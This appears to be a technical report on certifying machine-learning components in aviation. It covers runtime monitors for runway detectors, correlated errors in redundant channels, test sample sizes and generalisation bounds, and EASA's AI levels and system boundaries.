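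Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured both kinds of mistake on a network that finds runways in synthetic images. They tested three monitors on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The first monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. The second checked four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edge detail, against the training data. The third looked for unusual values inside the network.

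| Outcome | No monitor | All three monitors | Branch of the fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output accepted | 20.2% | 10.5% | Malfunction |
| Wrong output rejected | 0% | 9.7% | Loss |
| Correct output rejected | 0% | 31.1% | Loss |
| Correct output accepted | 79.8% | 48.7% | None |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Some test images came from outside the permitted approach path, however, and the position monitor is meant to reject those even if the network is right. The monitor inside the network was the most selective, catching 20% of errors while rejecting 11% of images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

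They also degraded the images artificially, which the position monitor cannot detect. These are some of the results for the image-property monitor.

| Degradation | Network wrong | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Light defocus | 24.6% | 17.3% | 26.7% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

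The monitor rejected nearly all images under light noise, including the two thirds that the network handled correctly, but let most errors through under frosted blur. To use a single detection rate in the fault tree, an engineer would have to know how often each kind of degradation occurs. The network's error rate has the same problem.

A monitor can do better if it can check the network's output against a physical fact. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. A network estimates where the runway's four corners are in the image and how uncertain each estimate is. Conventional software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, and calculates where the real runway's corners would appear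 from there. The four corners give eight coordinates, but position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the two extra coordinates can be used to detect an inconsistency. The monitor rejects the estimate if the calculated and estimated corners differ by too much given the network's stated uncertainties.

The researchers simulated a mistake in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The resulting mismatches were clearly distinct from those in normal images. However, the check gets weaker as the errors in the corners become more alike. If the network shifts all four corners in the same direction, the software may find a slightly different aircraft position that fits them almost perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor cannot detect the fault when the errors are perfectly correlated.

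### Errors that both channels share

Similar trouble affects redundant channels. Take two sign detectors that each miss 1 encounter in 100, with an alert if either one finds the sign. If their misses are independent, both fail together in

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 encounters,

which meets the sign detector's target of 2 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses happen in encounters that defeat both, such as those with strong glare. These shared misses alone occur in 1 encounter in 1,000. The remaining misses are independent, at 0.9% for each channel, so the total is

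0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108, or about 1 in 900.

The second channel cuts the system's failure rate by a factor of nine instead of a hundred, leaving it at five times the target. A third channel with the same weakness would lower the rate only to 1 in 1,000. To meet the target with two channels, the developer would have to limit shared misses to about 1% of each channel's misses.

Forsberg and colleagues warn that even two diverse networks with different training may produce the same misses and false detections, and they consider independence harder to establish for networks than for conventional equipment. Cima and colleagues, who are somewhat more hopeful, compare different networks to dissimilar versions of a program and think the networks will probably behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Both views are expectations, and neither group gives a figure that a developer could use in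 a fault tree.

The runway test by Dario and colleagues provides a measurement of independence, though for monitors instead of detectors. Used separately, the three monitors left 15.6%, 16.1% and 16.2% of images with undetected errors. Together they left 10.5%, close to the 10.0% expected if each caught errors independently of the others. However, two of the monitors rejected images almost at random with respect to the network's errors, and random rejections would also appear independent. On the degraded images, the monitor inside the network often added almost nothing to the image check.

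To check for correlated errors, as EASA asks, developers can run both channels on the same encounters. In 10,000 encounters, each detector in the example would miss about 100 signs. They should have about one miss in common if the channels are independent, and about eleven if they share a tenth of their misses. Glare has to be as common in the test as in service, because two detectors that would both fail at sunset could look independent in a good-weather test.

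Using different sensors, as in the Smart Eye, gives the developer a better argument for independence than retraining the same kind of network on the same images. A camera and an infrared sensor respond differently to low sun, but both may fail in thick fog, and a parked vehicle can hide a sign from either.

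## What test data can show about rare failures

To find out whether two detectors miss the same signs, a developer needs test encounters in which both could fail, and those are rare. The other approaches also depend on tests. An engineer takes the error rate in a fault tree from a test, and a team following learning assurance uses tests to decide whether its model is good enough. They all measure errors in one set of situations and draw conclusions about another, which includes the few situations that cause accidents. The conclusions they can draw depend on the size of the test and how closely it resembles service.

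### The size of the test

Pai's requirements leave a margin of 0.024 between the 10% of images that the network may miss in testing and the 12.4% that the safety target tolerates. Pai takes half of this margin, 0.012, as the tolerance ε and calculates how many samples will probably keep the measured error that close to the true one. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to η independent samples that each count as right or wrong:

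Pr( |true error − measured error| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

Pai wants this probability, δ, to be no more than 0.001, the same order of magnitude as the safety objective for the alert. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for η gives

η = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.6009 / 0.000288 ≈ 26,392.02

or 26,393 samples after rounding up. The inequality makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors, so this number is pessimistic. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative. For a miss rate near 0.1, it would reduce the number to roughly 6,800.

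Passing this test supports a claim about average recall, which even a network that fails completely in glare can satisfy. To test the safety target itself, the developer has to run complete encounters through the component and count the missing alerts. If the component fails with probability p per encounter, it gets through n independent encounters without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure-free test supports the claim "no worse than p" with 95% confidence if a component exactly at p would pass only 5% of the time:

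(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

For 99.9% confidence, ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 replaces the 3. The same formula works for failures per hour.

| Claim | Failure-free test for 95% confidence | For 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing alert in at most 2 in 10,000 encounters | 15,000 encounters | 34,500 encounters |
| Major condition, 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 690,000 hours |
| Hazardous condition, 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 69 million hours |
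| Catastrophic condition, 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 6.9 billion hours |

It is feasible to collect enough data to test the sign detector against its target. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year in four-hour flights, and passes two signs per flight, encounters 1,500 signs a year. Ten such aircraft with cameras could therefore record 15,000 encounters in a year. For the most demanding target in the table, 1,000 such aircraft would need 1,000 years to collect enough data.

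With or without machine learning, engineers split a catastrophic condition into parts that are allowed to fail more often, instead of testing for the whole condition directly. Two parts that are each allowed to fail about 3 times in 100,000 hours need some 95,000 hours of testing each, and if they are independent, their joint failure rate is about 10⁻⁹ per hour. This reduction in testing depends entirely on independence, which separate tests of the two parts cannot establish.

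A test that allows no failures can also reject good components. Suppose the sign detector fails in 5 in 100,000 encounters, a quarter of its limit. It would have a 53% chance of at least one failure in 15,000 encounters. The developer can instead choose a longer test that tolerates some failures. With 38,800 encounters and up to three failures allowed, the confidence is the same and this component passes 87% of the time. The developer has to choose the rule in advance, because anyone who keeps extending a test until the results meet the criterion will eventually pass a bad component.

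When failures are rare, labeling errors can outnumber them. The National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists annotation mistakes among the causes of poor performance, and they can also make test results unreliable. If annotators mislabel one encounter in 1,000, a test with 15,000 encounters contains about 15 wrong labels, while a component at its limit fails only three times. Someone would have to check every apparent failure by hand, and some apparent successes too.

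### What counts as one sample

All these numbers refer to independent samples. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same sign in the same light, so the second adds little. If each encounter supplies m images, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same encounter, N images are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones for measuring the average miss rate. With no correlation they are worth N, and with perfect correlation N/m, one per encounter. In the glare example ρ is only about 0.09, so twelve images are worth about six. A correlation this small hardly disturbs the measurement of recall, yet it makes missing alerts about 200 times as frequent as the binomial formula predicts.

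A cautious developer could satisfy Pai's sample size by taking one image from each of 26,393 encounters, but it makes more sense to run each of those encounters through the whole component. If no alert is missing, the developer has shown with 99.5% confidence that the safety target is met, which is much more useful than a precise figure for recall.

Encounters can also depend on each other. If the ten aircraft all fly from one base and pass the same 40 signs, each sign appears about 375 times in the 15,000 encounters, which is good evidence about those 40 signs. For signs elsewhere, the sample size is closer to 40. If the network fails on none of the 40, that rules out only a failure rate above about 7% among signs elsewhere. The right unit to count depends on the claim, so a developer who wants approval for all airports has to count airports as well as encounters.

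Durand and colleagues divided their runway detector's data by landing, so that images from one landing never appeared in both the training and the test data. Their test set has 3,488 real images, but these come from only nine flights. Even if the detector had found the runway on all nine, this would rule out only failure rates above 28% per approach. Showing that the rate is below their limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline was making more than 400 flights a week, so it could have recorded that many approaches in about a year and a half.

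They also deliberately trained the detector on every runway where they expected the aircraft to land, which they call "healthy" overfitting. This is sensible if the approval covers only those runways, but it makes good test results weak evidence about a runway the airline adds later.

### Bounds on the generalisation gap

Kaindl and Kramer hoped to bound a model's true error using its training data, which developers have in much larger quantities than test data. The difficulty is that training picks one model out of a vast number because it fits those data well. Any single model is unlikely to look much better on the data than it is, but among enough models, some will. If training could have produced |H| different models, adding up their chances of looking too good (the "union bound") changes the sample size to

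η = ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

A small network with 13,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2^416,000 different forms. For a network of this size and Pai's tolerance, the formula requires about a billion training samples.

If the developer fixed the model before the test, |H| is 1 and the formula again gives 26,393. Pai suggests that the same procedure can also determine the size of the training set, but the result would be far too low without a term for the number of possible models. The simple formula is valid only for data that the developer did not use to choose the model.

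Held-out data can lose this status gradually. If the developers compare 100 finished models on the same test set and keep the best, |H| is 100 and they need about 42,400 samples, which is still practical. If they study the failures, retrain and test again on the same images, |H| is unknown because it must count every model they might have arrived at. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate team keep the test set and tell developers only the general characteristics of the failures, such as "far from the runway". This helps, but even a general hint reveals some information about the test set, so a final test on fresh data is safer.

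Both kinds of bound limit only the average error. If the overall error is at most e, the error within a region of probability q is at most e/q, which is no limit when q is smaller than e. Pai's test would allow an overall error of up to 11.2%, so a network could be wrong on every image of a condition that makes up less than 11.2% of inputs. Improving the mathematics of the bound would not change this, because a network with that pattern of errors satisfies the bound.

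Tests of complete encounters can show more about rare failures than tests of single images, because the safety target is so much lower than the permitted error per image. If 1% of encounters have glare, a random test of 15,000 contains about 150 of them. If none of these fails, the failure rate in glare is below 2% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 2%, failures in glare alone would reach 2 in 10,000 encounters, which is the entire safety target. A developer who suspects that glare is a problem can test it specifically, and 1,500 encounters in glare without a failure would lower the limit to 0.2%.

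### What MLEAP found

EASA had left parts of its procedure to MLEAP, a two-year research project carried out by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They calculated bounds for three aviation applications, and EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) contains the results. The table gives the lowest and highest of four bounds for each network after training.

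| Application | Parameters | Goal | Bounds on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | About 13,000 | Reproduce an existing table of manoeuvres | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Finding dents in aircraft | About 7 million | 95% accuracy | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | About 310 million | At most 10% of words wrong | 7 to 16,425 |

The project team considers the bounds for the two large networks vacuous, meaning true but too high to rule anything out. According to the team, making them useful would in theory take more than a billion training examples. The bounds for the collision-avoidance network are small because it has few parameters and a huge amount of data, which its developers can generate from the table.

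A small bound on the network's average cost error does not show that the system will select the right manoeuvre. The network estimates a cost for each manoeuvre, and the system selects the one with the lowest estimated cost. Some costs differ by only 1%, so small errors can change the selection, and the bound does not limit how often this happens. The average also gives too much weight to situations where the correct output is to do nothing, because they make up most of the table.

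In a preliminary experiment, the team trained networks to classify small pictures of clothing. The measured gaps in the average loss were at most 0.4, but every bound was above 1. Shrinking one network to about 425,000 parameters brought two bounds below 1 but lowered its accuracy from 91% to 89%. For another type of network, the design with the best bounds was not the one that did best on validation data. A developer who chose a network for its provable bound could therefore end up with a worse detector.

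The project's attempts to meet the performance goals show how little a small test can establish. The test data contained only 11 lightning strikes, of which the original detector found seven, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 31% to 89%. A newer detector reached a precision of 98.9% on another set of 13 strikes, which the team counts as achieving the 95% goal. But an inspector who relies on the detector to find damage needs high recall, and its recall was 38.5%, which means it missed eight of the 13 strikes.

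The lightning images also did not cover all lighting conditions, paint colours and camera angles. The team looked for a general way to measure whether a data set is complete and representative. The project's executive summary, EASA's *MLEAP*, reports that more than fifteen factors influence these properties and that the team reviewed over 80 references. None of the methods the team tested could isolate even some of those factors. Experts had to interpret the results carefully, and the methods gave nothing useful for speech. The team still found the methods helpful for organising an assessment, but they do not produce a number that could be used in a fault tree.

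The team found that developers can mostly verify only local robustness properties. One method starts with a test image and all versions of it in which each pixel changes by no more than a set amount. It passes this set through the network layer by layer and calculates a region that contains every possible output. If every output in that region corresponds to "sign", no disturbance of that size can make the network miss the sign. This proof is stronger than testing a thousand random disturbances, but it applies to only one image. Glare also changes pixels by much more than such proofs usually allow. The National Academies add that these methods do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. However, developers can sometimes verify the whole input range of a network with only a few inputs, such as the one for collision avoidance.

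### Writing down the domain and checking coverage

Someone has to write down the conditions of use before developers can check whether the data cover them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), sets out these conditions for PYCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system. PYCASX has two neural networks, one that advises the pilot to climb or descend and one that advises the pilot to turn.

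The DLR researchers start with a table of operating conditions for the whole system, which includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and airspeeds up to 600 knots, and excludes adverse weather. For each network, they keep only the conditions relevant to its task and express them as the network's inputs. The vertical network receives the height difference between the two aircraft rather than their altitudes. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute and the network looks up to 60 seconds ahead, so the difference can be as much as 10,000 feet in either direction. The researchers then add the characteristics of the sensors. To find omissions, they diagram everything involved in an encounter, which led them to add the pilot's reaction time, and look at existing data sets. Independent experts should review the result.

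The domain for the horizontal network has 16 parameters, compared with six in MLEAP's version for a similar system. MLEAP's list omits aircraft type, so encounters with helicopters could enter the data unnoticed. It also omits each parameter's distribution, which EASA requires.

The longer list also has weaknesses. It sets the pilot's reaction time and the satellite navigation's position error to zero, which, taken literally, puts every encounter with a human pilot outside the domain. Its table format cannot show how the range of one parameter depends on another. The researchers fill in distributions only for parameters with a single value and leave the rest until they have collected data. If developers take those distributions from their own data set, the data will match the domain by definition, even if half the encounters in service look different. The distributions should come from a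 separate source, such as radar records of real traffic.

Once the domain is complete, developers can count how much data they have for each part of it. Take a sign detector with six parameters, such as distance and sun height, each divided into five bands. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so a test of 15,000 encounters averages less than one for each. Covering every pair of bands from different parameters is more realistic. There are 375 pairs, which average 600 encounters each, although the rare ones will have far fewer. This check would show if the data contained no low sun on wet taxiways, but it would not find a combination of three conditions that causes trouble only when all three occur together.

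It also would not reveal a parameter missing from the list. The National Academies describe a classifier for bears and dogs that relied on snow in the background. A developer who had listed the animal's size, pose and distance could have filled every cell in the table without testing a bear on grass. The DLR researchers acknowledge that developers often do not know which features a deep network will use.

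### Results by condition, and what simulation can add

Breaking down results by operating condition shows differences that the average hides. MLEAP's original dent detector had an average precision of 69% when a lamp lit the surface and 55% when it did not. Fog and blur raised the error rate of the runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested. Airbus's speech model, trained on recordings from French airports, performed worse on a wider range of accents.

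Distance made the largest difference to the performance of Durand and colleagues' runway detector, which met its limit only within 2 nautical miles. Their illustrative figures imply a failure rate of around 3% further out, more than 300 times the rate closer in. The aircraft can measure distance, but the same concentration of failures would be much more dangerous in a condition it cannot measure.

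The National Academies explain why models tend to perform badly in rare conditions. Training reduces the total number of errors, which can mean more mistakes in rare cases and fewer in common ones. Because hazardous situations are often unusual, a model's average performance can improve while its performance in those situations gets worse. This is probably the best general reason to expect error rates in testing to underestimate those in hazardous situations.

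Simulation can supply rare cases. A developer could generate 10,000 encounters in glare, measure the failure rate and multiply it by the frequency of glare in service. If 0.5% of the simulated encounters fail and glare occurs in 1% of real ones, failures in glare would occur in about 5 of every 100,000 real encounters. Real testing would need about a million encounters to include 10,000 with glare. Simulation can also cover encounters that would be too dangerous to stage, such as near-collisions.

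However, the simulation provides only the failure rate in glare, and the frequency of glare still has to come from observation. The failure rate in simulated glare may also differ from the real one, and generating more images will not reveal the difference. Durand and colleagues therefore want flight tests to validate the simulator, and they used synthetic images for training but kept the test set real. Their search for failures, which samples simulated conditions, also identifies a small set of conditions to test in real flight. To confirm that fewer than 1% of encounters in glare fail, a developer needs about 300 real ones without a failure. A test campaign at sunset could feasibly collect that many, but a claim of 1 in 10,000 within glare would again depend mostly on trusting the simulator.

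Altering existing images takes less work than collecting new ones but adds less, because the altered images show the same damage. MLEAP's team enlarged its damage data by rotating, blurring and brightening images, but the data still included only the same eleven lightning strikes, and the results did not improve as expected.

### After entry into service

Even a representative test reflects only the conditions when it was run. Airports install new signs and lights, airlines open routes to rainier places, and camera lenses age. Pai's failure probability stays constant only as long as the mix of inputs does, so the developer also has to justify how long that mix will last. The National Academies expect any system in an open environment to encounter new kinds of objects even within its domain, which makes regular retraining necessary.

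EASA calls the monitoring of an approved system "continuous safety assessment". How much it can detect depends largely on fleet size. A thousand aircraft with the sign detector would have 1.5 million encounters a year. At the target rate, about 25 alerts would be missing each month, and if the rate doubled, the increase to 50 would be obvious. Ten aircraft would have about three missing alerts a year at the target rate. Six would be no cause for alarm, because an unchanged component would produce six or more in about one year out of twelve.

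Someone also has to notice the failures. The system gives no alert when it misses a sign, so the developer would have to compare the aircraft's position with an airport map afterwards or have people review the video. Pilots' reports will cover false alerts much better than missing ones, because a crew that sees the sign and stops may never realise that the system should have warned them.

Catastrophic failure conditions are too rare to monitor by counting failures, even in a large fleet. The developer can instead monitor quantities that change earlier, such as the share of encounters in rain or the number of detections among the twelve images. If the share of encounters in rain rises from 10% to 15%, about 500 encounters are enough to show the change clearly. The developer can track such shares only for conditions it thought to record. Any other change would show up only in the number of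 detections, if at all.

After retraining a network, the developer has to repeat the test because the earlier results no longer fully apply. This is cheap if the encounters were recorded, since the old video can be used as input again. But the encounters that prompted the retraining, and any others that went into the training data, no longer count as independent test data.

### Evidence that could change minds

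Using test error rates in a fault tree assumes that they predict failure rates in service, which service experience can check. Before a system enters service, its developer could publish how often it expects each condition to occur and the failure rate it expects in each. After a year, anyone could compare these figures with what happened at airports that contributed no data. If the figures agreed for several different systems, it would be hard to argue that test results cannot predict performance in service. If the predicted rates for rare conditions were regularly several times too high or too low, engineers would have no good basis for choosing a safety margin.

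Supporters of learning assurance need evidence that stricter development produces fewer dangerous errors. Several teams could build a detector for the same task, some following the level D objectives and others the stricter level C objectives, and an independent group could test all the detectors on the same hidden encounters. This would be expensive, and the group would need about 235,000 encounters to distinguish reliably between failure rates of 2 and 1 in 10,000. If the level C detectors did no better, regulators would have little reason to treat the assurance level as a substitute for a measured failure rate.

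For system design, the most important evidence shows what happens when the network is wrong. To show that a monitor misses no more than 1% of dangerous outputs, a developer needs about 300 independent dangerous outputs, all of which the monitor catches. If the network produces one dangerous output in every 10,000 encounters, collecting 300 takes about 3 million encounters. Provoking errors artificially, with simulated fog or altered images, would be faster, but a monitor that catches those errors may still miss natural ones. A shared collection of errors from systems in service would help, especially if it included errors the monitor missed.

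## How an AI level is assigned

In EASA's scheme, how much evidence a developer needs depends partly on the harm a wrong output could do and partly on who makes the decisions. EASA grades the division of work between an AI-based system and its human user, from level 1A, where the system only improves the information a person receives, to level 3B, where no person takes part. This grade, called the AI level, helps determine which objectives apply, so the developer has to settle it early.

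### Two separate scales

The development assurance level reflects how critical an application is, and EASA calls the AI level "rather independent" of that criticality. If the traffic detector only shows the pilot where other aircraft are, its AI level is 1A, the lowest in Concept Paper Issue 2. But Cima and colleagues classify its worst failure condition as hazardous, which would normally call for assurance level B. That is above EASA's current limit, and the low AI level would not exempt the detector from that limit. Conversely, an assistant that shares flight planning with a pilot could have a high AI level even if its failures had only minor effects.

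The two scales partly depend on each other, because errors do less harm when a user can catch them. Without a pilot to catch it, the same error becomes catastrophic. Giving a system more authority therefore often raises both grades.

Each objective in Issue 2 has two markings, and developers have to look up both. One gives the lowest AI level (1A, 1B, 2A or 2B) at which the objective applies. The other shows, for each assurance level, whether the developer should meet the objective, should meet it with independent checking, or may choose whether to meet it.

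Moving from assurance level D to C adds the numerical bound on generalisation, among other things. Moving from AI level 2A to 2B adds objectives for working with a person:

- The system must support a shared awareness of the situation.
- In complex situations it must recognise a poor strategy and propose a better one, and it must be able to handle the user's rejection of the proposal.
- It must be able to change the division of tasks during operation, or accept a change from the user.

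These would make little sense for a display of nearby traffic. Other requirements no longer apply at the top of the scale. A level 3B system has no user, so EASA sees no need for it to explain its outputs to users, though engineers and accident investigators would still need explanations. Some ethics objectives also depend on the level. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, mark three as starting at level 1 and three at level 2.

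The level also affects how much existing rules may need to change. In 2024, EASA expected the EU's certification rules to need no changes for aircraft systems up to level 2A. For level 2B, it expected to write new guidance and perhaps adapt the certification specifications.

### From four functions to six levels

The scheme starts from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. As EASA summarises it, people process information in four stages, and a machine can take over the equivalent of each: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding between alternatives, and acting on the decision. For example, a pilot who taxis towards a closed taxiway sees the sign, works out that the way ahead is closed, chooses to stop, and presses the brakes.

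Parasuraman and colleagues describe a system with four values, one for each function's degree of automation, from low to high. For example, a system might automate the first function almost entirely and leave the other three to the pilot.

EASA reduces this profile to a single label. It builds on HARVIS, a European research project that distinguished between supporting a person in a function and performing the function automatically. Support for the first two functions gives level 1A, and support for decisions gives level 1B. EASA then divides automatic decisions and actions into four classes, according to what the user can still do:

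- **Directed:** the user can check every decision and intervene in every action.
- **Supervised:** the user can intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions with relative independence.
- **Safeguarded:** the user can override selected decisions and actions when an alert shows that safety or security requires it.
- **Non-supervised:** there is no user to intervene.

These four classes correspond to levels 2A to 3B.

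| AI level | What the system does | Authority left to the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the acquisition or analysis of information | Full | Predicting how fast an aircraft will climb, for an air traffic controller |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, with decisions under the user's direction | Full | Continuing an automatic landing at decision height, while the pilot can still break it off |
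| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot and discusses them in ordinary language |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, with a user who can step in | Limited, after an alert | Flying a fleet of drones whose operator can end one drone's flight |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically without a user | None | A fully autonomous flight |

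A system moves from Level 1A to 1B when it offers the user a course of action, whether it offers ten options or a single one to accept or amend.

Levels 2A and 2B differ mainly in how the user and the system divide the work. At 2A the division is fixed in advance and the system helps users reach their own goals, whereas at 2B the user and the system share a goal and can redistribute tasks as they go. During a descent, for example, the system might control speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim. If the pilot becomes overloaded, a 2B system could take over more of the work. The developer still fixes in advance the full set of tasks that the system may receive.

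At level 3A the user no longer follows each decision and steps in only when necessary, so it is less clear who is accountable. EASA considers accountability unchanged from current practice for levels 1 and 2, but it expected level 3 to need separate treatment.

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. By that definition, an automatic landing system that continues below decision height without asking the pilot has some authority. At level 2A, EASA still assigns full authority to the pilot, who can monitor and override the system throughout. This is reasonable for a single decision that the pilot is expecting, but it would be hard to defend for a system that made ten decisions a second, since nobody could check them all.

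The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers. In comments to Halldale, it cautioned against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This position conflicts with levels 2B and above and, read strictly, with the automatic decisions at 2A. Much of the disagreement is about whether a person who can override a decision still makes it.

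### Classifying a system

EASA has the developer first list each kind of user, along with their role, their expertise, and the goals and high-level tasks they will pursue with the system. A high-level task is a group of smaller tasks at the highest level of interaction between person and system, such as "descend the aircraft". The developer then uses the definition for that aviation domain to determine what belongs to the system, describes how people will operate it, and breaks down its functions. The developer chooses and justifies a level only after these steps.

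A hypothetical radio assistant shows how the rules work. The high-level task is to communicate with air traffic control. The assistant transcribes the controller's messages, suggests the next frequency, and at some sector boundaries retunes the radio by itself while the pilot monitors it and can intervene.

The developer classifies only the AI-based system and the tasks users perform with it. This leaves out purely human tasks, such as the pilot's conversation with the controller, and conventional automation, such as a circuit that switches to a backup radio when the main one fails.

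EASA also warns against dividing the system into small functions when assigning a level. The assistant's level depends on what it contributes to communicating with air traffic control. Its choices between similar-sounding words when transcribing a message do not determine the level, because the pilot was never supposed to supervise them. Viewed alone, this function could look like unsupervised decision-making at level 3B, since the assistant makes such choices many times a minute and nobody approves them.

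At that level of detail, transcription is 1A, the frequency suggestion is 1B and automatic retuning is 2A. The developer has to take the highest level that applies, so the whole assistant is 2A, even if pilots mostly use it to read transcripts. This prevents a developer from hiding one automatic function among several lower-level ones. The rule against slicing keeps internal technical steps from inflating the level.

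If the level is still in doubt, the developer should assume the higher one. For example, the assistant might retune the radio only after the pilot accepts its suggestion. EASA gives accepting a suggested frequency as an example of level 1B, and notes that a level 1 system may sometimes act automatically. But it also places the automatic execution of a user's decision at level 2A. A developer who cannot decide between the two should choose 2A.

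### Why the level stays fixed

Automation often varies during a flight. A pilot may hand-fly the take-off, use the autopilot in cruise and take over again when a sensor fails. A scale of automation can reflect these changes, but the AI level stays the same. For example, the radio assistant remains at 2A even if the pilot switches off automatic retuning.

The level reflects the most the system can do, regardless of what it is doing at a given moment, because EASA uses the level to select the objectives that the developer must meet before approval. For example, a virtual co-pilot may only display information for most of a flight, but its developer must already have designed and tested how it exchanges tasks with the pilot.

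Even a rarely used function can therefore add a lot of development work. If automatic retuning is the only 2A function, the 2A objectives apply to the development of the whole assistant, even if the developer promises to use retuning on only one flight in a hundred. A developer who wants a lower level has to remove the function. Because the level is fixed, it also gives little information about a particular moment in service. An investigator who wants to know who was in control before an accident needs the recorded data.

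### Changes in 2025 and 2026

NPA 2025-07, the first proposal for binding rules, keeps the two scales. EASA told Halldale that the proposal classifies systems by their level of authority and also uses their effect on safety to adjust the assurance requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal prepares for requirements at levels 1 and 2.

Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to level 3 and, according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, also adds a new lowest level. Issue 2 had described three main levels. By September 2026, EASA was presenting four to other aviation authorities, starting with level 0, "non-decisional information automation". A level 0 system acquires and analyses information but doesn't interact directly with a user and has no link to decision-making.

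An example of a level 0 system might be a model that sorts engine data in the background for storage. Issue 2 had no level that clearly covered such a system. Level 1A covers information presented to a user and level 3B covers unsupervised decisions, but this model neither presents information nor makes decisions. If it displayed its results to a mechanic, it would move to level 1. According to the blog post's description of the draft, levels 0 and 1A differ only in whether the system has direct contact with a user.

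The post also sets out the order of the questions that separate the levels: whether a person is directly in the loop, who makes the decision, and how much authority the AI has. This order should make classification easier to explain, but deciding when a user has really kept control is still difficult. The post uses "human-AI teaming" only for 2B, whereas Issue 2 used it for both 2A and 2B.

For level 3, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring instead of a person. The post presents both as ways to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

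Remote oversight fits level 3A well, but the operator relies on an alert and has no reason to look if the system does not recognise its own mistake. Delegated oversight seems intended for operations without a user. It is harder to reconcile with the law, because Article 14 requires that natural persons can oversee a system while it is in use. It also depends on another machine. To replace a person in a critical function, that machine would have to perform much better than the runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested.

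There may be time to work this out. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 or 3A systems before 2035 and expects the first 3B approvals in 2050.

### No comparable scale in the United States

The FAA's 2024 roadmap has no equivalent of the AI levels. It distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI regardless of who makes the decisions, so a radio assistant that only transcribes and a drone that flies itself could be in the same category.

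The FAA's view of AI as a tool is also hard to reconcile with a scale that ends in shared or transferred authority. EASA has some of the same reservations. To avoid personifying AI, it uses the term "situation representation" for systems and "situation awareness" for people, but it still describes level 2B as a form of teamwork.

Under EASA's scheme, for example, Collins Aerospace's altitude network would need an AI level as well as an assurance level. The AI level would probably be 1B, because the pilot decides whether to follow the network's recommendations. A company that wants approval from both agencies could reuse much of its evidence about the data and the model's performance, but would have to justify the AI level only to EASA.

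## Why an unclear system boundary leaves the AI level open

A manufacturer could sell the sign detector from the emergency braking system as a camera unit, as a warning system for the crew, or as part of a complete system that also applies the brakes. All three products would use the same neural network and miss the same signs. But the AI level could be anything from 1A to 3A, because a developer assigns the level to a system and must first decide what that system includes.

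### Two definitions of a system

EASA lets the developer decide where to draw the system boundary, but the developer should consider how the relevant aviation domain defines a system. For airborne equipment, the safety assessment standard ARP4761 defines it as a combination of interrelated items arranged to perform one or more functions. A camera, a computer and a braking controller can all belong to such a system, but the pilot cannot. In air traffic management, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 uses the wider term "functional system", which includes staff, such as air traffic controllers, and their procedures as well as the equipment.

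Under the airborne definition, the system boundary depends on which function the developer names. Finding No Entry signs requires only the camera and the network. Warning the crew also requires the braking controller and the flight warning system, and keeping the aircraft out of closed areas requires a connection to the brakes. An engineer could defend any of these boundaries.

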